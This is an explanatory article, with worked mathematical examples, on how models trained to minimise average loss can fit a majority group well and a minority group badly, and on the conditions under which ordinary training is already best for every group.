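# Why models trained for the best average accuracy can serve minority groups worse, even on representative data

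## What it means to minimise average error over a mixed population

A predictive model is a rule, usually worked out by a computer from past cases, that turns known facts about a person or thing into a guess about an unknown one. Lenders use such models to screen loan applicants, and courts use them to inform bail decisions. Developers usually pick the model with the smallest average error over everybody in the data. If the population mixes groups in which the same facts point to different outcomes, and one group is much larger than the rest, that model can fit the large group closely and a small group badly. This can happen even when the data contain every group in its true proportion. A "minority" here is a group with a smaller share of the population, whatever its social standing.

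### Features, labels and loss

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) opens with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used the birth and death records of Breslau to build a table of how many people were alive at each age. The English crown was then selling life annuities, which pay the buyer a fixed sum every year until death. It charged fourteen times the yearly payment, which was too little for young buyers and too much for old ones. Halley's table gave the odds of dying at each age, so it could be used to set a price for each age. In present-day terms, age is a *feature*, a measured fact used to make the prediction. Death within the year is the *label*, the outcome to predict. The Breslau records are the *training set*, the past cases with known outcomes.

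*Loss* is the penalty for one wrong prediction. Under zero-one loss a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, so the average loss is simply the error rate. Under squared loss the cost is the square of the distance between prediction and truth, which makes large misses count heavily. The *risk* of a model is its average loss over the whole population it will serve. Nobody can compute that number, because it depends on people whose outcomes lie in the future. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, give the standard substitute, which is the average over the training set:

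empirical risk of f = (1/n) × [loss(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + loss(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Here f is the model, x the features of a case, y its label, and n the number of cases. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing, from a family of possible models, the one for which this average is lowest. The formula does not use group membership and gives every case the weight 1/n.

### How the average splits by group

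Equal weight per case means unequal weight per group. Sort the cases into a group A and a group B, and the sum above falls into two parts. For the population as a whole this gives

R(f) = p_A × R_A(f) + p_B × R_B(f)

where R_A and R_B are the risks within each group and p_A and p_B are the group shares, which add up to 1. Overall risk is the average of the group risks, with the shares as weights. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, write the training loss in just this way, as a majority part plus a minority part. They point out that under strong imbalance the minority part can become negligible, so that the best settings for the whole lie very close to the best settings for the majority alone.

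Suppose a model is right for 97% of the people in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and for 70% of the people in the remaining 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 70 = 94.3%. Among 1,000 people it makes 57 mistakes, 30 of them among the 100 people in the smaller group. A second model has 98% accuracy in the larger group and 62% in the smaller one. Its overall accuracy is 94.4%, so empirical risk minimisation selects it. With these group sizes, a one-point gain in accuracy for the majority outweighs any change of less than nine points for the minority.

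Overall accuracy can also reveal only a limited amount about a group's errors, because a group with share p of the population can lower it by at most p, even if the model is wrong about every member.

### The college admission example

The best-known illustration comes from *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018), a workshop report. In the example, a model predicts college performance from high school data, including scores on the SAT, an American admission test. Students in the majority hire tutors, sit the test several times and report only their highest score, while students in the minority do none of this. Majority scores are therefore higher, and the same score indicates different college prospects in each group. A *group-blind* model, which receives no information about group membership, has to treat a given score the same way for everyone. If it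 cannot fit both populations at once, Chouldechova and Roth write, "it will fit the majority population", because the larger group has more effect on overall error.

Suppose tutoring and retaking add 60 points to majority students' scores, so that majority students do well at college if their reported score is at least 1,200, and minority students do equally well from 1,140. The model applies one cutoff to everybody, and the majority and minority again make up 90% and 10% of students. A cutoff of 1,200 makes no mistakes about the majority but wrongly rejects every minority student between 1,140 and 1,200. Lowering it to 1,190 would correctly admit minority students in that ten-point band, but it would also admit majority students in the same band, who will struggle. If both groups are spread evenly over these scores, the change adds nine mistakes for each one it removes. The cutoff with the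 lowest average error is therefore 1,200, the same as if the data contained only majority students.

A separate cutoff for each group would make no mistakes. Roth had made the same point in a talk at Penn Law School. The blog post *why might machine learning be unfair* (2016) describes a slide on which the smaller group is more creditworthy but has lower SAT scores, and the best single line denies credit to everyone in that group.

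This is an argument, not data, but its factual premise has some support. Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, found that only half of SAT-takers retake the test, that the rate is lower among low-income and underrepresented minority students, and that retaking raises scores substantially. Their finding makes it plausible, but does not establish, that equal scores predict different college results across groups. The claim also applies only if the model is group-blind and cannot fit both groups at once, conditions that people tend to omit when they repeat it.

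### Hardt's earlier argument about sample size

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt had published an early version of this argument in *How big data is unfair* (2014). Hardt observed that models generally improve with more data. Because there is always proportionately less data about a minority, models of minorities tend to be worse, and this would hold even with "a mythical source of unbiased training data". Hardt added that the disadvantage goes away if both groups form one homogeneous population, because the majority's examples then help the minority as well.

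A shortage of minority examples is a different problem from the one in the SAT example, and more data helps only with the shortage. If the training set becomes ten times larger with the same group shares, the model has ten times as many minority examples, so whatever it estimates from them becomes more reliable. The single cutoff stays at 1,200, because it is a compromise based on the group shares, and those have not changed.

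Hardt's essay also illustrates the second mechanism, with the example of social networks trying to detect fake user names. Among white Americans, a rare name is a typical sign of a fake profile, but in some ethnic groups real names are far more diverse. The same feature can therefore count for a label in one group and against it in another. Hardt noted that a 5% error rate might reflect the real difficulty of the task, or might come from a model that is perfect on most names and no better than a coin toss on ethnic ones. The second case would produce a 5% error rate if ethnic names made up only 10% of the total.

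### Sampling bias, biased labels and feedback

"Biased data" is too coarse an explanation for every such failure, though people often use it that way. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this with a story in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and collecting more pictures of women reduces the problem. A colleague has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates. He also collects more records of women, but this doesn't help because the labels are ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old.

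The smile detector lacked data on women. Such gaps often come from *sampling bias*, a systematic difference between the population in the data and the one the model will serve, and the natural remedy is better sampling. For example, about 45% of the images in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, come from the United States and 2.1% from India, and models trained on it do worse on Indian pictures of, say, bridegrooms.

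The hiring model suffered from *label bias*, meaning that recorded outcomes differ from true ones in ways that vary by group. A common example is the use of arrest records to measure crime. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of label bias from that of underrepresentation. They introduced both faults into the training data, left the test data unchanged, and measured the gap between groups in the true-positive rate, the fraction of actual positives that a model finds. In a standard data set on income, removing 80% of the women from training increased the gap between men and women only from 0.08 to 0.09, and removing all of them increased it to 0.21. Keeping the women but relabelling a fifth of the high earners among them as low earners had the same effect as removing all the women. Relabelling all the high-earning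 women increased the gap to 0.55. In a second data set, on employment, no amount of removal changed the gap between ethnic groups.

The third related problem is *feedback* from past decisions. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases the defendant, and police record more arrests where earlier predictions led them to send more officers. Feedback mostly acts by causing the other two problems. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) links feedback loops that change who enters the data to unrepresentative samples, and loops that change recorded features or outcomes to measurement errors.

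The SAT example assumes that all three are absent. The sample is exact, the college results are true, and no earlier model has affected the records. Real admission data would not meet all these assumptions, since a college has grades only for the students it admitted. But the single cutoff would still be 1,200 with perfect data, so the effect is separate from all three.

Suresh and Guttag use the term *aggregation bias* for the problem of using one model for groups in which the relationship between features and label differs. Their medical example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and sexes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to farming advice calibrated on the irrigated plains of Punjab, which is wrong for rain-fed Vidarbha. Aggregation bias doesn't require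 a minority, since a single model may suit neither of two equally sized groups. The difference in relationships causes the misfit, and the groups' relative sizes determine which group it affects most.

### What a representative sample does not rule out

A *representative sample*, or one "without sampling bias", contains each group in its true share, with members drawn at random within the group. This rules out gaps like the missing Indian bridegrooms, but labels can still be false, features can be uninformative, and groups can differ in size.

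Suppose one group makes up 5% of a representative sample of 10,000 people, which gives 500 members of that group and 9,500 others. If a developer estimates some rate near one half separately in each group, chance alone will typically put the estimate off by about 2.2 percentage points in the small group and 0.5 in the large one. Suresh and Guttag make the same observation about a 5% minority, but they call it "representation bias", a term they use for small groups in perfectly drawn samples as well as for badly drawn samples. A data set with 5,000 people from each group would be unrepresentative of this population, but developers sometimes build such sets on purpose to change the weights in the average. Others change the objective itself, as in minimax training, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group.

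### Capacity and regularisation

Whether a model can fit both groups at once depends partly on its *capacity*, the range of relationships that a model of its type can represent. A model that applies one cutoff to one score has very little capacity. If the application form also recorded how many times a student had taken the test, a model with enough capacity to combine that number with the score could apply a stricter cutoff to repeat takers. It might then serve both groups well without any information about which group each student belongs to.

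A flexible model can *overfit*, which means fitting chance patterns in the training set that do not recur in new cases. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) warn in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that making a model more complex to serve a minority better runs into this problem. But Duarte and colleagues note that very large neural networks can match their training data exactly and still predict well.

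The usual protection against overfitting is *regularisation*, a penalty or limit that favours simpler models. In its most common form, training minimises the empirical risk plus a penalty that grows with the size of the model's coefficients, the numbers that set how strongly each feature counts. One version of the penalty pushes many coefficients to zero, and another shrinks them all. Stopping training early has a similar effect. None of these methods uses group membership. But if a coefficient helps only a tenth of the population, it lowers the average loss by only a tenth as much as it lowers the loss for those people, while its penalty is the same as for any other coefficient of that size. A penalty that suits the average can therefore remove a coefficient that the small group needed.

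It is not obvious how often this matters in practice. Ceccon and colleagues deleted a whole group from training and saw hardly any change in several data sets, which suggests that the majority's pattern also fit the missing group in those cases. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a subgroup's allocation of training data is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others. The first questions to test are therefore whether real groups differ in how features relate to outcomes, and whether the misfit persists in models large enough to represent the difference.

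Even without selection bias, a gap in accuracy does not prove that the model fits the majority at the minority's expense. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) states that average performance will be equal across groups if predictions and outcomes have the same joint distribution in every group. This condition is demanding, and it can fail simply because one group's outcomes are harder for any model to predict from the available features. The value of a remedy depends on how much of the gap comes from this irreducible noise, how much from misfit and how much from having few examples. These proportions also affect whether the remedy is likely to help the smaller group rather than merely make predictions worse for the larger one.

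## Mathematical analysis: one model fitted to groups with different relationships

Noise, misfit and scarcity are hard to tell apart in real data, so the effect is easiest to see in an invented population, where each has an exact value.

### Two groups with different slopes

Suppose a model predicts an outcome y from a single feature x. Group A makes up 90% of the population and group B the other 10%. In both groups, x has mean 0 and variance 1. In group A the outcome is 1.0 × x plus noise with variance 0.1, and in group B it is 0.2 × x plus noise with variance 0.5. The model is group-blind and predicts b × x for everyone, so the slope b is the only parameter to fit. The training data are unlimited, so the fitted slope has no sampling error.

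For a member of group A, the prediction misses by (1.0 − b) × x plus the noise. Squaring the miss and averaging over the group gives the risk, and the same steps work for group B:

R_A(b) = (1.0 − b)² + 0.1

R_B(b) = (b − 0.2)² + 0.5

Empirical risk minimisation with squared loss, or *least squares*, finds the b that minimises 0.9 × R_A(b) + 0.1 × R_B(b). The derivative is zero at the minimum, so 0.9 × (b − 1.0) + 0.1 × (b − 0.2) = 0. The solution is b = 0.92, the average of the two true slopes weighted by group share.

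With that slope, the majority's risk is 0.106 and the minority's is 1.018. Separate slopes would give 0.1 and 0.5. Sharing a model therefore raises the majority's risk by about 6% and doubles the minority's. The gap between the groups is 0.912. Of this, 0.4 is the difference in noise, which no model that uses only x can remove, and the remaining 0.512 arises because the shared slope fits the minority worse.

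The pooled model serves the minority, group B, worse than predicting zero for all its members, which gives a risk of 0.54, about half the pooled model's risk for that group. Over the whole population, however, the pooled model does much better than predicting zero, with an average risk of 0.198 against 1.044.

### The squared-shares rule

At the minimum, the majority's share times the fitted slope's distance from the majority's slope equals the minority's share times the distance from the minority's slope. The distances are therefore inversely proportional to the shares. Here they are 0.08 for the majority and 0.72 for the minority, a ratio of one to nine.

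A group's *excess risk* is its risk minus the lowest risk any model could give that group. In this example it is the square of the distance between the slopes. If D is the difference between the two true slopes, then

excess risk of A = (p_B × D)²

excess risk of B = (p_A × D)²

and the minority's excess is p_A² / p_B² times the majority's. With shares of 90% and 10% the ratio is 81 to 1. D cancels out of the ratio and the noise never enters it, so the ratio is the same whether the groups differ slightly or enormously.

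| Group shares | Pooled slope | Majority's excess risk | Minority's excess risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.76 | 0.058 | 0.314 | 5.4 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.92 | 0.0064 | 0.518 | 81 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.992 | 0.00006 | 0.627 | 9,801 |

The ratio grows rapidly as the minority shrinks, mostly because the majority's excess approaches zero. The minority's excess has an upper limit of D², here 0.64, which is its excess under a model trained on the majority alone. At a 10% share, the minority's excess is already 81% of that limit. The share would have to rise to about 29% to reduce the excess to half the limit.

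The ratio of 81 is also per person. Among 1,000 people, the total excess is 51.8 for the 100 in the minority and 5.8 for the 900 in the majority, a ratio of nine to one.

The rule depends on squared loss and on x having the same spread in both groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) gives the general formula for linear models with many features, in which a group's influence on the pooled coefficients depends on its weight multiplied by how much its features vary. If x had a variance of 4 in group B, the pooled slope would fall to 0.75 and the ratio to about 20. Other losses can divide the harm between the groups differently. In the SAT example, with zero-one loss, the single cutoff caused no extra errors for the majority.

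### Covariate shift and outcome shift

None of the effects above would occur if both groups had the same slope. Groups can differ greatly without any conflict between them, so the kind of difference matters more than its size. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* describes the main cases.

Under *covariate shift*, the groups have different distributions of features, but the same features imply the same outcomes in every group. For example, one group may be older, while people of the same age face the same risk in both groups. The best possible model that ignores group membership is then also the best for each group, and adding group membership as an input doesn't improve it. A less flexible model, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, can still fit the most common ages better than others.

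Under *outcome shift*, the groups have the same distribution of features, but the same features predict different outcomes in each group, as with the two slopes. Real groups often differ in both their distribution of features and how those features relate to outcomes.

People with the same features can have different chances of an outcome depending on their group, even when the features seem to work identically in both groups. Suppose that in every group, a disease causes a certain symptom in 80% of sick people, and 10% of healthy people also have the symptom. If 20% of one group have the disease, a member with the symptom has a 67% chance of being sick. If only 5% of another group have it, a member with the symptom has a 30% chance. A model that reads only the symptom has to give both people the same estimate.

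That single number is why a group-blind model must lose accuracy. Take everyone with the same features x, and let q be the fraction of them who belong to group B. If their average outcomes are m_A in group A and m_B in group B, the best single prediction under squared loss is the average of m_A and m_B weighted by 1 − q and q. The loss above what separate predictions would give is

q × (1 − q) × (m_A − m_B)²

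Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, show that the average of this quantity over all x is exactly how much the lowest achievable average risk rises when the model doesn't know the group. For the two slopes, it is 0.09 × 0.64 = 0.0576, the difference between the pooled average risk of 0.198 and the 0.14 that separate slopes would achieve. A neural network with unlimited data would do no better without knowing the group, because the best function of x alone is still the line 0.92 × x.

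The expression is zero if m_A equals m_B, the case called covariate shift. It is also zero if q is 0 or 1, which means that nobody in one group has the same features as anybody in the other, so the features reveal the group. In the SAT example, a record of how often students took the test might do this.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, prove a matching result for yes-or-no outcomes. They define the *benefit of splitting* as the worse-off group's loss under the best group-blind model, minus the worse-off group's loss when each group has its own best model. With perfect knowledge of the population, this benefit is never negative. It is largest when the groups have similar features but different outcomes for the same features. Under precise conditions on those two factors, they show that every group-blind model must sacrifice accuracy in one group or the other,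 and that neither more data nor another type of model removes the conflict. Applied to the two slopes, the same definition gives 0.16, because the fairest compromise, a slope of 0.6, leaves each group with an excess risk of 0.16.

Developers are often not free to train a separate model for each group. Fallah and colleagues point out that in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is usually read as prohibiting separate lending models for protected groups, and civil rights law discourages them in hiring. Developers have more freedom in medicine, where Wang and colleagues argue that using a sensitive attribute can be legal and ethical if it makes predictions more accurate.

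### The frontier of achievable risks

The pooled slope of 0.92 is one of many compromises. Each value of b gives a pair of risks, one per group. Some slopes are worse for both groups than another slope would be. For example, b = 1.2 serves both groups worse than b = 1.0. The pairs that remain after discarding such slopes form a frontier, along which one group can gain only if the other loses. The frontier runs from b = 1.0, the best slope for the majority, to b = 0.2, the best for the minority.

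| Slope | Majority's risk | Minority's risk | Average risk | What the slope achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.100 | 1.140 | 0.204 | Lowest majority risk |
| 0.92 | 0.106 | 1.018 | 0.198 | Lowest average risk |
| 0.60 | 0.260 | 0.660 | 0.300 | Lowest risk with equal weight per group |
| 0.35 | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.523 | Equal risks |
| 0.20 | 0.740 | 0.500 | 0.716 | Lowest minority risk |

The slope that minimizes average loss, 0.92, is close to the one that fits the majority best. Fitting the majority alone would raise the average risk only from 0.198 to 0.204. Reducing the slope slightly below 0.92 would lower the minority's risk by nine times as much as it raised the majority's. Training stops at 0.92 because the majority is nine times as large, so the two changes cancel in the average.

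*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2023) studies this frontier for any loss and any set of features. It calls the average-loss choice "Utilitarian", and other aims lead to other points. Minimax training would choose a slope of 0.35, which roughly halves the minority's risk compared with the average-loss choice but makes the majority's about five times as high. Much of the increase in the majority's risk comes from the groups' unequal noise. If their noise were equal, minimax training would choose a slope of 0.6.

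Liang and colleagues also treat fairness, meaning a smaller difference between the groups' risks, as a separate goal, which can lengthen the frontier. They call a set of features *group-balanced* if each group has lower risk than the other under the model that is best for it. When features are group-balanced, a smaller gap cannot justify a choice that harms both groups. The features in the example are group-balanced because the majority has the lower risk at a slope of 1.0 and the minority has the lower risk at 0.2.

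It would fail if the noise in group B had a variance of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Even at the minority's own best slope, the majority would then have a risk of 0.74 and the minority 0.90. Equalizing the risks would require a slope of 0.1, which would raise both to 0.91. Liang and colleagues call such features *group-skewed*, and expect them when the features are more informative about one group than the other. They cite earlier research in which SAT scores predicted later grades better for high-income students than for low-income ones. The final version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), concludes that someone who values fairness could justify making both groups worse off only when the features are group-skewed.

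If the features reveal the group, the conflict between the groups' accuracies disappears. The set of achievable risk pairs becomes a rectangle, and its best corner gives each group its lowest possible risk, here 0.1 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. Minimising average loss reaches that corner. The only way to narrow the remaining gap is levelling down, which raises the majority's risk towards 0.5 without helping the minority.

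### When minimising the average is already best for every group

That corner is the subject of the main counter-argument to the whole effect. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, set out to explain a puzzle. Researchers had built special methods to help the worst-off group, but with flexible models these often did no better than ordinary training. Singh and colleagues prove that ordinary training is already optimal for every group under two conditions:

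- *Recoverability*: some function in the model class identifies each person's group from the features without error. If group membership is itself a feature, this holds automatically.
- *Expressiveness*: the model class can splice its members together. For any two models in the class and any function that sorts people into two sets, the class also contains the model that uses one for the first set and the other for the rest. Decision trees of unlimited depth can do this, because a tree can split on the group and then grow a different subtree on each side. Large neural networks can come close.

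The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a model f has the lowest average loss in its class, but another model h in the class has a lower loss in group B. Recoverability means that a function in the class can identify the members of group B. Expressiveness means that the class also contains a spliced model that uses h for those people and f for everyone else. The spliced model has a lower loss than f in group B and the same loss everywhere else, so its average loss is lower. This contradicts the assumption that f has the lowest average loss, so no such h exists.

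Group size hardly matters to the argument. If group B makes up a share p of the population and h lowers its loss by g, splicing lowers the average loss by p × g. A small p makes this reduction small, but exact minimisation still requires it. The squared-shares rule applies only when helping one group harms the other.

Both conditions are necessary in the two-slope example. A simple linear model that receives group membership as an extra feature can add a constant for members of group B, but it cannot change their slope. Because x has mean zero in both groups, the best constant is zero and the slope stays at 0.92. For a neural network with no information about the group, the best prediction is also 0.92 × x. Only a model that meets both conditions, such as a linear model with a term for group membership multiplied by x, finds the slopes 1.0 and 0.2.

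Singh and colleagues also prove two weaker versions. One covers groups that a model can identify only in part. If some function picks out at least a fraction k of a group's members and no one else, ordinary training does as well as the group's own best model on at least that fraction. The theorem guarantees nothing for the remaining members, who can end up worse off. Suppose a marker identifies 60% of group B in the two-slope example. Those people get their correct slope of 0.2. The other 40%, who make up 4% of the population, are grouped with the 90% majority, so the slope for everyone without the marker rises from 0.92 to 0.97 and the excess risk for these unmarked members of B rises from 0.52 to 0.59. Group B's average still improves a great deal, which would hide the harm to them.

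The other version does not require group membership to be recoverable from the features. It again assumes covariate shift, meaning that group membership does not help predict the outcome once the features are known. If training also finds the best possible prediction for every combination of features, ordinary training is still optimal for every group.

To test the theorem, Singh and colleagues trained five types of model on 36 combinations of data set and grouping. The data sets included American census records, hospital data and records of reoffending, and ranged from 299 people to nearly 379,000. The researchers did not alter the group shares. For each type of model, they compared the worst-off group's results under ordinary training, minimax training, and separate models for each group. They used equivalence tests, which start from the assumption that two methods differ by at least 0.01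 and check whether the data rule this out. An ordinary significance test would have been little use, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

On the training data, random forests (collections of many decision trees) passed the comparison with separate models. Neural networks narrowly failed on log loss, a penalty for misplaced confidence, but passed on accuracy. Logistic regression, a simple linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, failed by a wide margin on log loss. Limiting decision trees to a depth of 2 also removed the evidence that ordinary and minimax training were equivalent, as the theorem would suggest. However, trees of depth 4 gave stronger evidence of equivalence than trees of depth 8.

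On new cases, the result was the same for all five types of model. The tests ruled out that ordinary training was, on average, less accurate for the worst-off group than either alternative by a percentage point or more. This is reassuring about ordinary training but only weakly supports the theorem, because logistic regression also passed, and it cannot give two groups different slopes. The groups in these data sets probably differ little in how features relate to outcomes, or the differences seldom turn a yes into a no, so an expressive model had little conflict to resolve.

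In their main experiments, Singh and colleagues also gave every model the group label, so recoverability held by design. They repeated the experiments without the label and report preliminary evidence that the partial version of the theorem holds for random forests and neural networks.

Expressiveness fails when a developer chooses a model that is too simple, perhaps for interpretability, and a different model would fix it. Recoverability is harder to fix, since no model can supply information that the features lack. It fails badly when the only feature is a single test score, but may nearly hold when the data is rich. Liang and colleagues cite research that used purchase records to identify people's gender almost perfectly, and their income bracket, race and political ideology fairly well.

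Large neural networks trained on images can meet both conditions and still serve a minority badly. The theorem concerns loss on the training data, and a very large network can bring that close to zero for every group without learning anything that works for new members of the minority. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) attributes this to a preference for simple solutions. A single classifier could in principle serve both groups by relying on the features that cause the label, but training settles on a simpler rule that suits the majority. Singh and colleagues set aside errors from small samples, and their proof assumes that training minimises only the average loss. If training also penalised complexity, the added penalty for the spliced model might outweigh the reduction in average loss.

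### Calibration within groups

Before Singh and colleagues, Liu and colleagues had found another way in which ordinary training serves groups better than its critics assumed. They show that low loss alone tends to make a model *calibrated* within each group, which means that its scores match how often the predicted outcome occurs there. For example, of the group's members who receive a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out to have the outcome. Many researchers had treated calibration as a constraint that developers need to impose.

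The reasoning starts from the best possible predictor that knows both the features and the group, which is calibrated in every group by construction. A model whose risk is close to that predictor's must usually make similar predictions, so it must be nearly calibrated as well. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, Liu and colleagues prove that

calibration gap in a group ≤ 2 × √(excess risk / group share)

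where the calibration gap is the average distance between a group's scores and its true rates, and the excess risk is the model's overall risk minus that of the best predictor. The group share is in the denominator, so the guarantee is weaker for small groups. An excess risk of 0.001 limits the gap to 0.07 in a group with 90% of the population, but only to 0.2 in a group with 10%.

This is an upper limit, and the true gap may be much smaller. But Liu and colleagues also construct cases in which the gap does depend on group size. In these cases, as the number of training examples n grows, the overall excess risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, while the calibration gap shrinks no faster than 1/√(p × n), where p is the share of the smallest group. Since p × n is the number of examples from that group, calibration in the worst case depends on how many minority examples there are, even when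 the overall excess risk is low.

The tendency was strong in experiments on two real data sets whose group proportions were left unchanged. One contained census records of 48,842 people. Liu and colleagues used it to train a logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, without gender or race as inputs, and sorted people into ten bands by score. In every band, the margins of error around the groups' actual rates of high income overlapped. Calibration by group improved with more training data and got worse when the researchers removed features or strengthened the penalty on complexity.

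Liu and colleagues draw their conclusion under three conditions: the model class is rich enough, there is enough data, and the features roughly predict the group. These are close to the conditions of Singh and colleagues, with sample size added. The two-slope population fails the condition that features predict the group. For people with x = 1, the pooled model predicts 0.92 and the average outcome is 0.92, so a check on the whole population shows no error. But the average outcome for these people is 1.0 in the majority and 0.2 in the minority.

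Even when calibration holds in every group, it is a weak standard, because a model that gives everyone their group's average outcome is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between members of the same group. Liu and colleagues also prove that, when groups differ in how common the outcome is and prediction is imperfect, a model with low enough risk must give people with the same outcome different average scores depending on their group. In their experiments, this difference did not shrink as the training data grew.

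### How chance errors fall on each group

With unlimited data the pooled slope is exactly 0.92. With a finite sample it will come out a little higher or lower, and Fallah and colleagues show that the two groups do not share the consequences equally. Suppose the estimated slope is 0.92 + d. Working out the risks again gives

change in majority's risk = d² − 0.16 × d

change in minority's risk = d² + 1.44 × d

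change in average risk = d²

If d is 0.05, the average risk rises by 0.0025, which hardly anyone would notice. The minority's risk rises by 0.0745, about thirty times as much, and the majority's falls by 0.0055. If d is −0.05, the average risk rises by the same 0.0025, but the minority's falls by 0.0695 and the majority's rises by 0.0105. An error of this size would be typical with about 125 training cases if x follows a bell curve.

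The terms proportional to d cancel in the average risk because it is lowest at 0.92, where small movements in either direction barely change it. They don't cancel within either group, because neither group's risk is lowest there. More data shrinks all these changes in risk, but it shrinks the change in the average much faster. With a hundred times as many cases, a typical d is 0.005. The average risk then rises by 0.000025, while the minority's risk rises or falls by about 0.007, almost 300 times as much. Overall accuracy can therefore be stable from one training run to the next while a small group's accuracy changes noticeably.

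Chance may help either group. Fallah and colleagues prove, for a simple case in which the spread of the features is known, that with enough data each group has close to an even chance of a lower risk than under the exact solution. Both groups cannot have a lower risk at once, because the weighted average of their risks is never lower than under the exact solution.

Collecting equal numbers of people from each group does not ensure that these errors raise both groups' risk by the same amount on average. Both groups' predictions use the same estimated coefficients, so a poor estimate harms both, but it does more harm to the group whose features are more spread out. Fallah and colleagues simulated two groups with 15 features. When each group had 30 people but one group's features were two and a half times as spread out, that group's risk rose more. When the features were equally spread out but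 one group had 50 people and the other had 30, the two risks rose by about the same amount.

They also work out how to divide a fixed budget for data collection. If the spread of the features is known, more of the sample should come from the group with greater weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more varied features. If the spread is unknown and the groups' true coefficients are far apart, the best division moves towards equal numbers. In either case, the sample's composition is separate from the weights. A developer can collect extra minority data to estimate the pooled slope more precisely, but if the groups are weighted at 90% and 10%, the slope being estimated is still 0.92.

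Sample size also limits the obvious remedy of fitting a separate model to each group. Splitting can never hurt when data are unlimited, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may hurt a small group in practice because the group's own model overfits. In the two-slope example, a slope estimated from m members of group B has an expected excess risk of roughly 0.5/m, the noise variance divided by the number of examples. The pooled model's excess risk for that group is 0.518, so a separate slope is better even with only a handful of examples. But if the true slopes were 1.0 and 0.9, the pooled model's excess risk for the minority would be just 0.0081, and a separate slope would need more than about 60 minority examples to beat it. A separate model with many coefficients would need many more.

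## Mathematical analysis: regularisation, limited capacity and training time

Singh and colleagues prove that ordinary training can be best for every group, but their proof assumes that training minimises only the average loss. In practice, developers also penalise large coefficients, limit the size of the model and stop training early. All three tend to keep the model from learning patterns that would lower the average loss very little, such as those found only in a small group. A small group can therefore lose accuracy even when the model could have served everyone well.

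### A penalty on a feature that matters to one group

Suppose a feature is zero for everyone outside a group with share p. Inside the group it has mean 0 and variance 1, and each unit of it raises the outcome by g. (In the two-slope example, x multiplied by membership of group B is a feature of this kind.) The model gives the feature a coefficient c, and the rest of the model already fits perfectly. For a member of the group, the prediction misses by (g − c) times the feature, plus noise. Half the mean squared error over the whole population is therefore

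½ × p × (g − c)² + a constant

An *L1 penalty*, the kind that pushes coefficients to zero, adds k × |c|, where k is its strength. For a positive c, the derivative of the total is k − p × (g − c), which is zero at c = g − k/p. If k/p is larger than g, the best coefficient is exactly zero, so

c = max(0, g − k/p)

With g = 0.5 and k = 0.05, a 10% group loses the feature entirely, while a 90% group keeps a coefficient of 0.44.

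A *ridge penalty*, which shrinks coefficients without removing them, adds (k/2) × c². Setting the derivative to zero gives

c = g × p / (p + k)

With k = 0.1, this is 0.25 for the 10% group and 0.45 for the 90% group.

The excess risk for members of the group is (g − c)². As long as neither coefficient reaches zero, the L1 penalty shrinks each group's coefficient by k/p, so the excess risk of a 10% group is 81 times that of a 90% group. The squared-shares rule gave the same ratio for groups in conflict, but here the minority could keep its full coefficient without increasing the majority's risk.

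More data helps because it reduces chance variation, so developers can usually use a weaker penalty. If k falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the 10% group keeps 0.45 of its 0.5.

### How rescaling changes the penalty

The size of the effect depends on how developers prepare the features. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) study 0-or-1 features, such as a marker for group membership, in models with an unpenalised constant. If the feature is 1 in a fraction q of cases, its variance, q × (1 − q), replaces p in the formulas above.

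This quantity is 0.09 for both q = 0.1 and q = 0.9, so the penalty shrinks a marker for the majority as much as one for the minority. Most of the error still falls on the minority, because if the penalty removes the marker, the constant becomes the overall average outcome. When the groups' averages differ by g and the minority has a 10% share, the constant is wrong by 0.1g for the majority and 0.9g for the minority.

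Many developers *standardise* features first, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Larsson and Wallin show that an L1 penalty then reduces the coefficient by k / √(q × (1 − q)), instead of k / (q × (1 − q)). Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes the reduction k for every q. With g = 0.5 and k = 0.05, a feature present in 10% of cases has a coefficient of 0 without rescaling, 0.33 after standardising and 0.45 after dividing by the variance. A feature present in 1% of cases still has a coefficient of 0 after standardising. For a ridge penalty, standardising is enough to make the shrinkage the same for rare and common features.

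Two other common methods, which rescale by a feature's range or its largest value, leave 0/1 features unchanged. The choice of method can change which features have the most weight in a model. In one real data set, Larsson and Wallin found that the five features with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of zero after rescaling by the largest value.

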